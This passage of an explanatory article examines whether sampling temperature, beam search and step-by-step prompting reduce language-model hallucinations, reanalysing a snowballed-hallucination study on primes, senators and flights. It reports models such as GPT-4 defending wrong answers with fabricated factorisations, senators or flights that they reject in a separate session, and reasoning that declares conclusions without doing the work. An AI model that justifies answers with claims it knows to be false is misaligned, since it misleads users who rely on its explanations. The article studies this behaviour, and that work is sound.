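# Whether sampling temperature, beam search and chain-of-thought prompting remove language-model errors

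## How a language model chooses its words, and what the three remedies change

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, which sets billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how probable each possible continuation is. A chatbot such as ChatGPT uses a model to answer a question by treating the question as text to continue. Some answers are fluent but false, and researchers call these hallucinations. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes a typical case in which a widely used chatbot gave three different wrong titles for one researcher's doctoral dissertation.

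Retraining a model is expensive, so it would be convenient to remove such errors by changing how an existing model generates text. A developer can easily make three such changes. They can lower the sampling temperature, which makes the output less random, use beam search, which looks for more probable text, or ask the model to reason step by step before it answers. All three leave the model's weights unchanged, so any improvement has to come from getting different text out of the same model. Researchers have tested each change, and in one experiment all three together, with mixed results.

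### From logits to text

A model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.72) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities add up to 1. A separate procedure then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. This repeats until the procedure picks a special end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

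The probability of a whole answer y, made of tokens y_1 to y_n, given a question x, is therefore a product with one factor for each token:

P(y | x) = P(y_1 | x) × P(y_2 | x, y_1) × … × P(y_n | x, y_1, …, y_(n−1))

Decoding is the procedure for picking words, and the model's weights do not determine that procedure. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, limits the term to procedures that turn a model's output probabilities into text. It treats prompting, the choice of words that go into the model, separately. By this definition, temperature and beam search are decoding methods, while a request for step-by-step reasoning is a prompt.

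No step in the loop checks whether a statement is true. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next word of existing text, and as OpenAI points out, none of that text is labeled true or false. A high probability means that a continuation fits the patterns in the training data. Such a continuation usually agrees with the facts, but a false answer can have the highest logit.

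### What temperature changes

Temperature is a positive number T that divides every logit before the softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / sum_j exp(z_j/T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, p_i is the probability of drawing that token, and the sum runs over all candidate tokens. At T = 1, temperature leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A lower T gives the most likely token a larger share of the probability, and a higher T spreads the probability more evenly.

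Take a question with three candidate answers, each a single token, and suppose that the model gives a wrong answer the highest logit.

| Candidate | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 2 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Right answer | 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Another wrong answer | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

(Rounding makes two of the columns add up to 1.01.) At T = 1, a random draw gives the right answer about one time in four. Lowering T to 0.5 halves that chance. Raising T to 2 increases it a little, to 0.31, but increases the chance of the other wrong answer by more.

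The three candidates are in the same order in every column. In general, temperature can widen or narrow the gap between two tokens' probabilities, but it cannot reverse their order. Dividing one token's probability by another's cancels the sum and leaves p_i/p_j = exp((z_i − z_j)/T). If z_i is the larger logit, this ratio is above 1 at every positive T.

In the example, the right answer's probability also cannot pass one third at any T. The probability simplifies to 1/(u + 1 + 1/u), where u = exp(1/T), and u + 1/u is never less than 2. It approaches one third as T grows and the three candidates become equally likely. The ceiling depends on the logits and would be higher with a much weaker third candidate, but a token in second place can never pass one half, because the token above it always has at least as much probability.

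Lowering the temperature reduces errors when the right answer has the highest logit. If the first two labels in the table are swapped so that this is the case, the share of wrong answers falls from 33% at T = 1 to 13% at T = 0.5, and towards zero as T approaches zero. These errors occur because random sampling sometimes picks a lower-ranked answer.

So the effect of a low temperature on a whole test depends on the mix of questions. Suppose the model's most probable answer is right on half the questions and wrong, as in the table, on the other half. Accuracy is then 45.5% at T = 1 and 50% as T approaches zero. This net gain of 4.5 points is much smaller than the change on each half, because accuracy rises to 100% on the first and falls to 0% on the second.

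### Greedy decoding and sampling from a shortlist

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. It is the limit of sampling as the temperature T approaches zero. The sampling formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so software generally treats that setting as greedy decoding. Because greedy decoding involves no random draw, it in principle gives the same output whenever the input is the same. A wrong answer is therefore repeatable, which is convenient for testing but doesn't help the reader.

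Two other methods keep the random draw but shorten the list of candidates first. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1 and draws from them. Nucleus sampling, or top-p sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold p, so the list grows when many continuations are plausible and shrinks when few are. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced nucleus sampling to improve the style of long passages. In tests with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, beam search produced repetitive loops, while plain sampling became incoherent because there were tens of thousands of improbable tokens and, at every step, a real risk of drawing one of them.

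Neither method was designed to check facts. In the worked example, setting k = 2 at T = 1 removes the third candidate and raises the right answer's probability from 0.24 to 0.27, still well below the wrong answer's 0.73. Setting p = 0.6 leaves only the wrong answer on the shortlist.

### Beam search

When an answer is longer than one token, the most probable first token may not begin the most probable answer. Suppose a model has to name the author of a novel, and every name is two tokens long. The first token is "John" with probability 0.6 or "Mary" with probability 0.4. If it is "John", the second token is "Smith" with probability 0.4, "Brown" with 0.3 or "Clark" with 0.3. If it is "Mary", the second token is "Shelley" with probability 0.9 or one other surname with 0.1. Greedy decoding chooses "John" and then "Smith", for a total probability of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. It misses "Mary Shelley",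 which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, because it discarded "Mary" at the first token.

Beam search guards against this by keeping several partial texts alive. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, a study of machine translation, set it out as an algorithm with one parameter, the beam size n:

1. Start with an empty text and a score of 0.
2. Extend each unfinished text on the list by every token in the vocabulary. The score of each extended text is the old score plus the logarithm of the new token's probability. Finished texts, which end in the end marker, stay as they are.
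3. Keep the n texts with the highest scores and discard the rest.
4. If the best text on the list is finished, return it. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Adding logarithms ranks texts in the same order as multiplying probabilities. With n = 1 the procedure is greedy decoding. With n = 2 it keeps both "John" and "Mary" after the first token and returns "Mary Shelley" after the second.

Lowering T cannot change how tokens rank by probability at a single step, but it can change how whole texts rank, because the softmax normalises probabilities separately at each step. In the example, lowering T to 0.5 raises the probability of "John Smith" to 0.33 and reduces that of "Mary Shelley" to 0.30. A low temperature therefore favours the most probable token at each step, while beam search favours the text that scores best as a whole.

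Beam search is not guaranteed to find the most probable text. Stahlberg and Byrne note that with a common vocabulary size of 32,000 tokens, the possible translations of 20 words or fewer already outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. No program can list them all, and a beam search that keeps a few texts at a time examines only a tiny fraction. In their textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models*, Xiao and Zhu (2025) put the useful beam size in practice at two to five and note that sampling is now the more common choice for open-ended text. According to Wang and colleagues, beam search does well where the length of the output is fairly predictable, as in translation and summarisation.

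Beam search is also still useful for short factual answers. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, drew ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions from a small Google model, Gemma 3 4B, and found that 30 to 50% of the draws repeated an earlier one when the answers were short. Beam search instead returns distinct candidates, which they used to estimate the model's uncertainty. This method uses the lower-ranked candidates, so it doesn't show whether the top-ranked one is any truer than a greedy answer.

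Researchers in machine translation distinguish two kinds of failure. A search error occurs when the decoding procedure fails to find the text that the model gives the highest probability. A model error, in the sense of Stahlberg's review *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), occurs when the model gives a worse text a higher probability than a better one.

If Mary Shelley wrote the novel, greedy decoding makes a search error when it outputs "John Smith", and a beam of two removes that error. If John Smith wrote it, the model error is that "Mary Shelley" has the higher probability, and greedy decoding gives the right answer only because it misses the more probable one. A better search would then give the wrong answer. Beam search can be relied on to improve answers only where the model already ranks true texts above false ones.

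### Asking for the steps first

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. The original form put several worked examples into the prompt. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that simply asking for the steps could achieve much of the same effect. They called this method zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting because the prompt contains no examples.

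The procedure runs the model twice. The first prompt is the question followed by "Let's think step by step", and the model continues with a passage of reasoning. The second prompt is the first prompt followed by that reasoning and a short phrase to elicit the answer, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the model continues with the final answer. Kojima and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout but note that any decoding method would work, so step-by-step prompting can be combined with any temperature or beam size.

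Temperature and beam search act on probabilities that the model has already computed for a given text. A request for reasoning steps changes the text, so the model computes new logits. The answer then comes from P(answer | question, request, reasoning) instead of P(answer | question), which can rank the candidates differently. For the candidates in the table above, if the logits after the reasoning were 1 for the leading wrong answer, 3 for the right one and 0 for the third, the right answer would have a probability of 0.84 at T = 1, far above the ceiling of one third.

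The logits are not guaranteed to move in that direction, because the same model generates the reasoning, one token at a time, and any false step becomes part of the text that the answer depends on.

The results of Kojima and colleagues fit this picture, though some may be less reliable than others. With text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, the request raised accuracy on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems, from 17.7% to 78.7%. Eight worked examples raised it to 93.0%. On GSM8K, a harder set of school mathematics problems, the request raised accuracy from 10.4% to 40.7%. Accuracy hardly changed on problems that need only one step. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, it fell from 68.8% to 64.6%.

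On StrategyQA, which asks questions that combine several facts, the score rose from 12.7% to 54.8% with the request to reason, but the apparent gain came from the wording used to extract the answer. When the team changed that wording to "The answer is", the model scored 54.3% without the reasoning and 52.3% with it. The arithmetic gains were almost unchanged in the same check. The request therefore seems to have helped where an answer had to be worked out, but these tests give no sign that it helped where a fact had to be recalled.

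Newer systems often produce such steps without being asked. A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's system card for its o3 and o4-mini models (2025) describes this training as large-scale reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on chains of thought. Because the training changes the model's weights, a comparison between a reasoning model and an ordinary one reflects both the extra text and the extra training. A cleaner test keeps the same model and varies the length of its reasoning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) does this by changing the models' effort settings or token budgets.

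### How to count the errors

Whether a remedy "removes errors" depends on what happens to questions that the model declines to answer. Much of the evidence comes from closed-book questions, which a model must answer from its training, without documents or search. SimpleQA is a widely used set of about four thousand short questions that researchers often put to models in this way. In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, a second language model compares each response with a reference answer and marks it "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". (OpenAI estimates that about 3% of the questions are themselves faulty, so small differences deserve little weight.)

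The three measures below are shares of all the questions and add up to 100%. Accuracy is the share answered correctly, the hallucination rate is the share answered incorrectly, and the abstention rate is the share the model declines to answer, for instance by replying "I don't know".

Zhao and colleagues split the hallucination rate into two factors:

hallucination rate = answer rate × error rate among the answers given

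The answer rate is the share of questions on which the model does not abstain, and accuracy is the answer rate times the share of answers that are right. A model that answers 40% of the questions and gets 70% of those answers wrong has a hallucination rate of 28% and an accuracy of 12%. If it instead answers 70% of the questions and gets 75% of those answers wrong, its hallucination rate is 52.5% and its accuracy is 17.5%. Someone who looks only at accuracy would see an improvement of nearly half and miss that the number of false statements has almost doubled. If the results on the original 40% did not change, about 82% of the newly attempted answers were wrong.

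A model that always abstains has a hallucination rate of zero but is useless. A lower hallucination rate is therefore evidence of better answers only if accuracy does not fall.

Real systems differ in this way. On SimpleQA, OpenAI reports that o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The older model has slightly higher accuracy across all the questions, but about 76% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with about 54% for the newer model.

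Accuracy and hallucinations both rose between OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and its successor, o3. On PersonQA, a set of questions on public facts about people, OpenAI reports an accuracy of 47% and a hallucination rate of 16% for o1, compared with 59% and 33% for o3. OpenAI does not specify the denominator of the hallucination rate in the system card. If it is all questions, which is consistent with the reported figures, o1 answered 63% of them and o3 answered 92%, and the error rate among answers rose from about 25% to 36%. OpenAI says o3 makes more claims overall, and therefore more accurate and more false ones, but adds that the cause needs more research.

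## An experiment that tried all three remedies: primes, senators and flights

In 2023 GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, answered that 9677 is not prime and justified this by claiming that 13 × 745 = 9677. The number is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. When researchers asked the same model in a new session whether 13 is a factor of 9677, it correctly answered no. Missing knowledge is therefore a poor explanation for the error, because the model could supply the fact that refutes it.

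Here, a snowballed error is a false claim that a model makes to support an earlier mistake but rejects in a separate session. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) collected about 2,650 of these errors, which they call snowballed hallucinations, from three models. They then tried higher temperatures, beam search and a request for step-by-step reasoning on the same questions.

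The experiment tested three models that are far weaker than current systems. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 powered ChatGPT in the spring of 2023. LLaMA-2-70B-chat is an open model from Meta, which the team added for the 2024 version of the paper. The error rates below are therefore a poor guide to today's chatbots, but the experiment is still useful because it compares all three remedies on one set of questions.

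### Three sets of 500 questions

The team wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions. Each question in the first set asks whether a number is prime. The numbers are 500 randomly chosen primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so the right answer is always "Yes". A model that answers "No" can only justify it with a false factorisation.

For the senator questions, the team paired the US states with twelve well-known colleges and asked whether the state ever had a senator who studied at the college. They removed by hand every pair for which such a senator exists, so the right answer is always "No". A model that answers "Yes" has to name a senator who doesn't fit.

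Each flight question lists 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asks whether a series of flights leads from one city to another. In the published example, a traveller starting in city B can reach F and M, and from there K, D, J and I. The destination, city E, is among the other seven cities, and no flight connects the two groups. Every question has this structure with different letters, so the right answer is again always "No". A wrong answer must include a flight that is not on the list. Unlike the senator questions, these need no knowledge from training, because the prompt contains every relevant fact.

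Zhang and colleagues gave every question in a set the same right answer so that every wrong answer would come with a specific claim they could check. They used greedy decoding for the main test and sorted every response into yes or no. Because there was no category for abstention, the error rate is also the hallucination rate.

For each wrong answer, the researchers extracted the supporting claim and asked the same model about it in a new session, where the original answer could not influence the reply. For primes, they asked about each proposed factor, for example "Is 9791 divisible by 13?" For senators, they asked separately whether the person had represented the state and whether the person had attended the college. For flights, they supplied the list again and asked whether the flight in the claim was on it.

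A claim counts as recognised, and the error as snowballed, only if the model rejects the claim in the new session. Some claims fail this test. For example, GPT-4 said that Willis Smith, a real senator from North Carolina, graduated from Dartmouth College, which he never attended. In the new session it repeated the mistake and added a graduation year. That error looks more like a false belief than a justification the model could have refuted.

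### An answer in the first word

The models got most of the questions wrong. The table gives the share of wrong answers in each set and, below that, the share of supporting claims that the model recognised as false.

| Model and measure | Flights | Primes | Senators | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, wrong answers | 82.0% | 67.8% | 30.6% | 60.1% |
| GPT-3.5, false claims recognised | 96.6% | 36.9% | 64.1% | 68.6% |
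| GPT-4, wrong answers | 88.4% | 74.8% | 87.0% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4, false claims recognised | 94.3% | 92.5% | 74.3% | 86.8% |
| LLaMA-2-70B-chat, wrong answers | 97.4% | 49.6% | 53.0% | 66.7% |
| LLaMA-2-70B-chat, false claims recognised | 97.3% | 86.7% | 97.0% | 94.6% |

These percentages come from the paper's counts. The recognition rates that Zhang and colleagues report, 67%, 87% and 94%, average the three sets with equal weight. For one of the figures behind those averages, the appendix wrongly gives 98 out of 153 senator claims as 68.6% instead of 64.1%.

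GPT-3.5's results on primes were an exception, because in the new session it accepted almost two thirds of its own false factorisations. Most of these errors were therefore not snowballed, and weak arithmetic is enough to explain them. By contrast, all three models rejected well over 90% of the flights they had invented.

Zhang and colleagues propose that the models make these errors because they answer before they reason. People usually answer a yes/no question before they give their reasons, and the models did the same. The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 95.67% of GPT-4's responses and 98.40% of GPT-3.5's, and LLaMA often answered within the first few tokens. The model therefore has to work out the answer in a single pass, before it has written any reasoning. According to a proof about what a transformer can compute in one pass, this may be impossible for the prime and flight questions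 once the numbers or flight networks are large enough.

Once the model has produced its first word, every later token depends partly on it. After "No, 9677 is not a prime number", the model will usually give factors, whether or not any exist, because explanations in the training data mostly agree with the answers they follow.

This account fits the senator questions less well, because they depend mainly on recall and the proof does not cover them. A model could still have trouble answering them in one pass, because answering properly means going through a state's senators and checking where each one studied.

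Because OpenAI kept updating its models, the team repeated the direct questions in March 2024. GPT-3.5's overall error rate had risen from 60.1% to 88.6%, while GPT-4's had fallen from 83.4% to 75.9%. Error rates within the individual question sets changed more. On senators, for example, GPT-3.5's rose from 30.6% to 74.2%, and GPT-4's fell from 87.0% to 52.6%. The models still often recognized their errors, with GPT-4 rejecting 94% of its false claims. The phenomenon therefore persisted after the updates, but the individual error rates evidently depended heavily on the model version.

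### Temperature: almost no change in the total

If a model starts its answer with the wrong word because that word is the most probable, random sampling will sometimes pick the right one instead. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the test at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9. They also tried beam search with ten beams on LLaMA only. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

| Model and setting | Flights | Primes | Senators | All |
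|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, T = 0 | 82.0% | 67.8% | 30.6% | 60.1% |
| GPT-3.5, T = 0.6 | 81.4% | 62.0% | 31.0% | 58.1% |
| GPT-3.5, T = 0.9 | 80.6% | 62.4% | 32.6% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4, T = 0 | 88.4% | 74.8% | 87.0% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4, T = 0.6 | 87.6% | 73.0% | 84.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4, T = 0.9 | 87.4% | 75.4% | 84.6% | 82.5% |
| LLaMA, T = 0 | 97.4% | 49.6% | 53.0% | 66.7% |
| LLaMA, T = 0.6 | 91.8% or 99.0% | 57.2% | 63.0% | 70.7% or 73.1% |
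| LLaMA, T = 0.9 | 85.8% | 62.8% | 53.4% | 67.3% |
| LLaMA, ten beams | 91.8% or 99.0% | 35.2% | 73.0% | 66.7% or 69.1% |

These figures also come from the counts, and a few differ from the printed percentages. The appendix swaps GPT-4's percentages for primes at the two higher temperatures and prints GPT-3.5's 310 prime errors at T = 0.6 as 63.2%.

The double entries for LLaMA reflect a more serious conflict. For flights at T = 0.6 and under beam search, one table in the appendix gives 459 errors and another gives 495. The higher number is easier to believe, because the second table also lists 487 recognised claims at each setting, and 459 wrong answers cannot contain 487 recognised false claims. But the two settings share exactly the same flight figures in both tables, so one row may simply be a copy of the other. (In their data repository, *Snowballed Hallucination*, Zhang and colleagues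 also ask anyone who downloaded the flight questions before 27 May 2023 to download them again because of an issue with the earlier file.)

Temperature made very little difference for the two OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 produced 619, 612 and 619 snowballed errors at the three settings, and GPT-4 produced 1,086, 1,055 and 1,049.

GPT-4's flight results show why. Suppose its most probable answer to every question had a 70% chance of being sampled at T = 0.9. Random draws would then have cut the error rate from 88.4% to about 65%, because many wrong answers would have become right and there were few right answers that could become wrong. The observed error rate of 87.4% implies a chance of about 99%. On this rough calculation, the wrong first word was so much more probable than the right one that sampling at a temperature of 0.9 almost never changed the answer.

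LLaMA's total also barely changed, from 1,000 wrong answers at T = 0 to 1,010 at T = 0.9, because 58 fewer errors on flights nearly offset 66 more on primes. Greedy decoding was wrong on almost every flight question, so there were few right answers for random sampling to change. On primes, greedy decoding was right about half the time, and sampling changed more right answers to wrong than wrong answers to right.

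Zhang and colleagues did not test top-k or nucleus sampling. They argue that both methods only narrow the choice of tokens, so they can only make the model more likely to commit to an answer immediately. This argument is reasonable when "Yes" and "No" are already the most likely first tokens, as they clearly were in the OpenAI models.

### Beam search: fewer errors on primes, more on senators

Beam search looked more promising, because it can still choose a response that begins with the less probable word if the rest is probable enough. Zhang and colleagues (2023) made this argument in the first version of their paper but could not test it, because OpenAI's interface offered neither beam search nor the token probabilities they needed to program it themselves. They were later able to test it with LLaMA.

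Suppose, using invented probabilities, that a model asked whether a certain prime number is prime gives "No" a probability of 0.6 and "Yes" 0.4. After "No" it has to write a factorisation, and since many pairs of numbers look equally plausible, the best complete response might have a conditional probability of only 0.05. After "Yes" it can repeat that the number is prime, with a conditional probability of 0.5. The complete responses then have probabilities of 0.03 for "No" and 0.20 for "Yes". Greedy decoding answers "No", while a beam search that keeps both openings answers "Yes".

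LLaMA's results on primes went in this direction. Its errors fell from 49.6% to 35.2%, or by 72 questions. On senators they rose from 53.0% to 73.0%, or by 100 questions. If the lower count for flights is correct, errors there fell by 28, and the total across all three tasks was 1,000 both before and after beam search. With the higher count, the total rose slightly. The changes on primes and senators are probably too large to be due to chance, since the difference between two error rates, each based on 500 questions, has a standard error of about three percentage points.

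The same preference for predictable text may explain the worse results on senators. In the published examples, GPT-4's wrong answers repeat the question almost word for word as a statement before giving a name. If LLaMA's wrong answers had the same form, most of their words would have been highly probable, while a denial can continue in many ways. None of the reported results tests this explanation, but it would account for why the same procedure helped on one set and hurt on another, since the more predictable response was true in the first and false in the second.

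Beam search did not reduce snowballing either. LLaMA produced 946 snowballed errors with greedy decoding and 947 with ten beams, although the doubt about the flight counts also applies to the second number.

### Reasoning before the answer

Prompting a model to reason step by step directly addresses the problem of early commitment, because it puts the reasoning before the answer. Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step-by-step", the phrase introduced by Kojima and colleagues, to the end of each question and read the responses by hand.

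| Model | Flights | Primes | Senators | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, direct question | 82.0% | 67.8% | 30.6% | 60.1% |
| GPT-3.5, step by step | 27.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| GPT-4, direct question | 88.4% | 74.8% | 87.0% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4, step by step | 4.2% | 7.4% | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| LLaMA, direct question | 97.4% | 49.6% | 53.0% | 66.7% |
| LLaMA, step by step | 87.2% | 73.4% | 40.0% | 66.9% |

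The request removed 84% of GPT-3.5's errors and 95% of GPT-4's, far more than anything else tried in the experiment.

LLaMA gained nothing overall, making 51 fewer errors on flights and 65 fewer on senators but 119 more on primes. A longer response helps only if the model can carry out the steps, and LLaMA evidently reached the wrong conclusion about primes more often when it reasoned first than when it answered directly.

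Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2023 that snowballed errors still occurred in 95% of the cases in which the model failed under this prompt. That is true of GPT-4, but it gave only 58 wrong answers out of 1,500, and 55 of those answers contained a snowballed error. Under the direct prompt, it had produced 1,086 snowballed errors. The number of snowballed errors therefore fell by about 95%, while their share of wrong answers rose from 87% to 95%.

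GPT-3.5's published average snowball rate has the opposite fault. At 44.25%, it looks like a large improvement, but it is the mean of 88.5% on flights and 0% on primes, where there were only two errors to examine. Pooling the errors gives 123 out of 141, or 87%.

Zhang and colleagues wrote on a conference slide that beam search, higher temperatures and step-by-step prompting "all fail to fix" the problem. The figures support this for temperature and beam search. But step-by-step prompting fixed most of the problem for the two OpenAI models on these questions, so the paper's wording, that the phenomenon does not disappear, is more accurate.

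The errors that remained show the same process on a smaller scale, within the reasoning. In one response about flights, GPT-3.5 wrote that there were three options from city E, when there were only two. It then completed the list with a nonexistent flight to city C, which it rejected in a separate session. Delaying the final answer does not prevent this, since any intermediate statement can be the early mistake. Zhang and colleagues also saw responses that reached the right answer through invalid steps, so the accuracy figures overstate how much of the reasoning was sound.

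### Three questions in one

The team suspected that the request had worked so well because the tasks were simple. They wrote three more sets of 500 questions, each combining three questions of the earlier kind. They tested the two OpenAI models on these sets with the same request to reason step by step, and left out LLaMA because it had already done poorly.

A composite question about primes has the form "Are any of the following numbers not prime: 2171, 2843, 1289?" The team drew the numbers from the primes, so the right answer should be "No", but the printed example is faulty because 2171 is 13 × 167. A composite question about senators names a university and asks which of three states have had a senator who went there. The right answer is that none has. A composite question about flights gives three pairs of cities and asks the model to check each pair.

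Overall, GPT-3.5 got 60.2% of these questions wrong and GPT-4 got 56.9% wrong, but neither got more than half wrong on every set.

Some increase was inevitable because a composite question counts as wrong if any of its three parts is wrong. If each part has an error rate e and the errors are independent, the composite error rate would be 1 − (1 − e)³. The next table compares this prediction with the results, using the step-by-step error rates on single questions as e.

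| Model and set | Single question | Predicted for three | Observed for three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, flights | 27.8% | 62.4% | 98.2% |
| GPT-3.5, primes | 0.4% | 1.2% | 42.8% |
| GPT-3.5, senators | 0.0% | 0.0% | 39.6% |
| GPT-4, flights | 4.2% | 12.1% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4, primes | 7.4% | 20.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4, senators | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.2% |

The observed rates are far above the prediction in every row, so accumulated independent errors explain only a small part of the failure. When Zhang and colleagues read the responses, they found that the models had again committed to an answer before working it out, despite the request. Snowballed errors also returned. GPT-4 rejected 656 of the false claims behind its 853 wrong answers (77%), and GPT-3.5 rejected 691 of 903 (also 77%).

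The wording may also have contributed, at least on the senator questions. Asking which of three states had such a senator implies that at least one of them did. The single questions did not imply this, so the two versions differ in more than the number of parts.

A developer could add worked examples to the prompt to show the model the right order of steps. Zhang and colleagues mention this remedy but point out that the developer would have to know in advance what kind of reasoning a question needs, which is often impossible with complex questions.

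### The trouble with one right answer per set

Every question in a set had the same right answer, which made false claims easy to find but the results harder to interpret. A model that always gives the same answer will score either 0% or 100% on such a set. GPT-4's error rate of 83.4% is much higher than the 50% expected from random guessing, which suggests a systematic bias toward one answer rather than just a lack of knowledge.

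Such a preference could also be mistaken for recognition. A model shows that it recognises a false claim by answering "No" in the new session, so the expected answers are as follows.

| Set | Right answer | Wrong answer | Answer that counts as recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | Yes | No | No |
| Senators | No | Yes | No |
| Flights | No | Yes | No |

A model strongly biased towards answering "No" would deny that 9677 is prime and later deny that 13 divides it. The test would count this as a snowballed error, even though neither answer depended on any knowledge of the number. GPT-4's results on primes are compatible with such a bias. So are the results from March 2024, when GPT-4 was wrong on 98.8% of the primes and rejected 96.8% of its false factorisations, while GPT-3.5 was wrong on 94.6% and rejected 99.4%.

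The same leaning cannot explain the other two sets, where the model's mistake is to answer "Yes" and it must answer "No" to recognise that mistake. These sets supply 740 of GPT-4's 1,086 snowballed errors and most of the other two models'. When asked whether the primes were composite, GPT-4 got 70.4% of the questions wrong, although the right answer was "No". A leaning towards the word "No" would have helped it there, but a leaning towards judging numbers to be composite might explain both results.

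Other researchers encountered the problem with the prime numbers within months. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, used the same 500 primes to compare GPT-4's March and June versions, and asked the model to think step by step. In the original test, which used only primes, accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

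Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that the right answer was always "Yes". They tested the models on 500 composite numbers in the same range, each the product of two primes above 30. The March version of GPT-4 almost always called these numbers prime too. The June version almost always called numbers composite, whether or not they were prime. On this evidence, the model's default answer had changed but not its ability to test for primes.

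They also looked at the reasoning. In one response the March version correctly listed all the primes up to 139 as possible factors of 19997 and then, without doing any division, declared that none of them divides it. The conclusion was right, but nothing in the response supports it. Zhang and colleagues, who ran GPT-4 in April and May 2023, between the two versions, measured low error rates on primes with step-by-step prompting. Those rates may not reflect sound reasoning, because a model that lists some divisors and then declares the number prime would pass their test almost perfectly.

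Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers. On the balanced set, GPT-4's March version was right 59.6% of the time when asked directly and 84.0% when asked to reason first. This 24-point gain is much smaller than the 67-point gain that Zhang and colleagues found on primes alone, but the comparison is loose because the prompts were also worded differently.

The choice of composite numbers probably explains much of the apparent conflict between the 84% accuracy and the finding that the March version almost always answered "prime". Chen and colleagues drew theirs uniformly from the range, and about two thirds of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 are even or end in 5, so their last digit shows that they are composite. If GPT-4 still got 97.6% of the primes right, an overall accuracy of 84.0% implies that it got about 70% of the composites right. A model would score about that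 on composites if it recognised the ones that are even or end in 5 and called nearly all the others prime.

Sometimes GPT-4 did try to divide but made mistakes. It wrote that dividing 4323 by 3 gives 1441 with a remainder and concluded that 4323 was prime, but 3 × 1441 is exactly 4323. In another case it miscalculated 2647 divided by 7 and still reached the right answer, because the mistake did not affect whether there was a remainder.

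The GPT-3.5 results show how much the outcome can depend on the exact prompt. Chen and colleagues found that the March version scored 49.6% on the balanced set under a step-by-step prompt, no better than chance. It tended to answer "No" before reasoning. Sometimes the reasoning then correctly concluded that the number was prime, but the scoring used the "No". Zhang and colleagues used a version from one or two months later and a differently worded request, and counted only 2 errors on the same 500 primes. They judged the responses by hand, which may also have affected the count where the first word and the conclusion disagreed.

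The perfect scores on senators call for similar caution. A model that lists a few senators, finds no match and concludes that none exists will get all 500 questions right, even if its list is incomplete. The team removed the pairs for which a matching senator does exist, and those would have shown whether the models could also find a match. For flights, the equivalent test would use questions where a route is possible.

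The check in the new session also lacks a control. All the claims in it are false, so a high recognition rate could mean either that the model can tell true claims from false ones or that it rejects most claims. There is a little evidence against the second explanation. GPT-3.5 accepted most of its false factorisations, and GPT-4, asked about one of the senators it had named, correctly confirmed that he had represented New Hampshire before denying that he had attended the University of Pennsylvania. Including an equal number of true claims would have shown which explanation was right.

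The team also did not ask the models about false claims that other models had made. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this with six models on questions about medical images. After adjusting for each model's general tendency to accept wrong answers, it found that all six accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers. If the same held for primes, senators and flights, the recognition rates would understate how well the models could spot these falsehoods from another source.

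Even a clean recognition rate would not establish the cause, because a model can reject a claim it made earlier without the early "Yes" or "No" having produced that claim. Later experiments test this more directly by deliberately supplying the early mistake and observing what follows. The improvement under step-by-step prompting supports the proposed cause but does not prove it, because the prompt changes both how much working the model writes and where the answer appears.

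The flight questions are the strongest evidence. The prompt supplies all the facts, a bias towards one word cannot explain both the mistake and the later rejection, and the models rejected over 90% of the flights they had invented. The language-model testing tool garak also includes these questions as a probe for false claims about impossible routes. A model that denied every route would pass this probe, so a good result means little unless the model also finds some routes that exist.

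## Temperature: 35 models answering from documents at four settings

The prompts for the flight questions contained every relevant fact, yet GPT-4 got almost nine in ten of the questions wrong at all three temperatures. Companies similarly give language models documents and ask questions about them, and people often recommend setting the temperature to 0 for this work.

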